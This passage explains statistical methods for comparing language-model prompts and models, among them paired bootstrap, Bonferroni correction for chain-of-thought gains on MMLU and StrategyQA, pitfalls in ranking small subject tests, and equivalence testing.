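Each comparison used a paired bootstrap. A program draws a sample of questions at random from the test, as many as the original contains and with repeats allowed, and keeps both of the model's answers to each one. It recalculates the gain, then repeats the process many times to see how often the gain disappears. A threshold of 0.00027 requires well over 4,000 repetitions, because with only 1,000, a probability of 0.00027 can't be distinguished from zero.

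After the correction, 59 of the comparisons showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where much of the gain came from questions with equations. Another 10 were on StrategyQA, so CoT seems to help with some questions that need several steps but no calculation.

The other comparisons don't show that CoT has no effect. The corrected threshold is about 3.6 standard errors, so on a test of 250 questions where the prompts disagree on 30%, a gain must reach about 13 points to pass, compared with seven at the usual threshold. Bonferroni's method is deliberately strict, and with small tests it will miss many real but moderate gains.

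Sprague and colleagues were less careful when they listed the MMLU subjects that benefited most. For Llama 3.1 70B, medical genetics ranked second out of 57 subjects, with 57% of its errors removed. But that subject has only 100 questions, and the score rose from 93% to 97%, a net change of four answers. Picking the top few of 57 small tests will nearly always turn up a gain like this.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines these corrections in one statistical model, which treats the language models under comparison as fixed and the questions, or groups of related questions, as a random sample. The same approach would work for comparing several prompts on one language model. Mandujano Reyes tried it on six language models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects, and recommends accounting for both pairing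 and the number of comparisons before claiming that one model ranks above another.

A claim that two prompts are equally good needs a different test. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. Llama 3.1 8B's result on GSM8K would pass with a margin of three points and fail with a margin of one.
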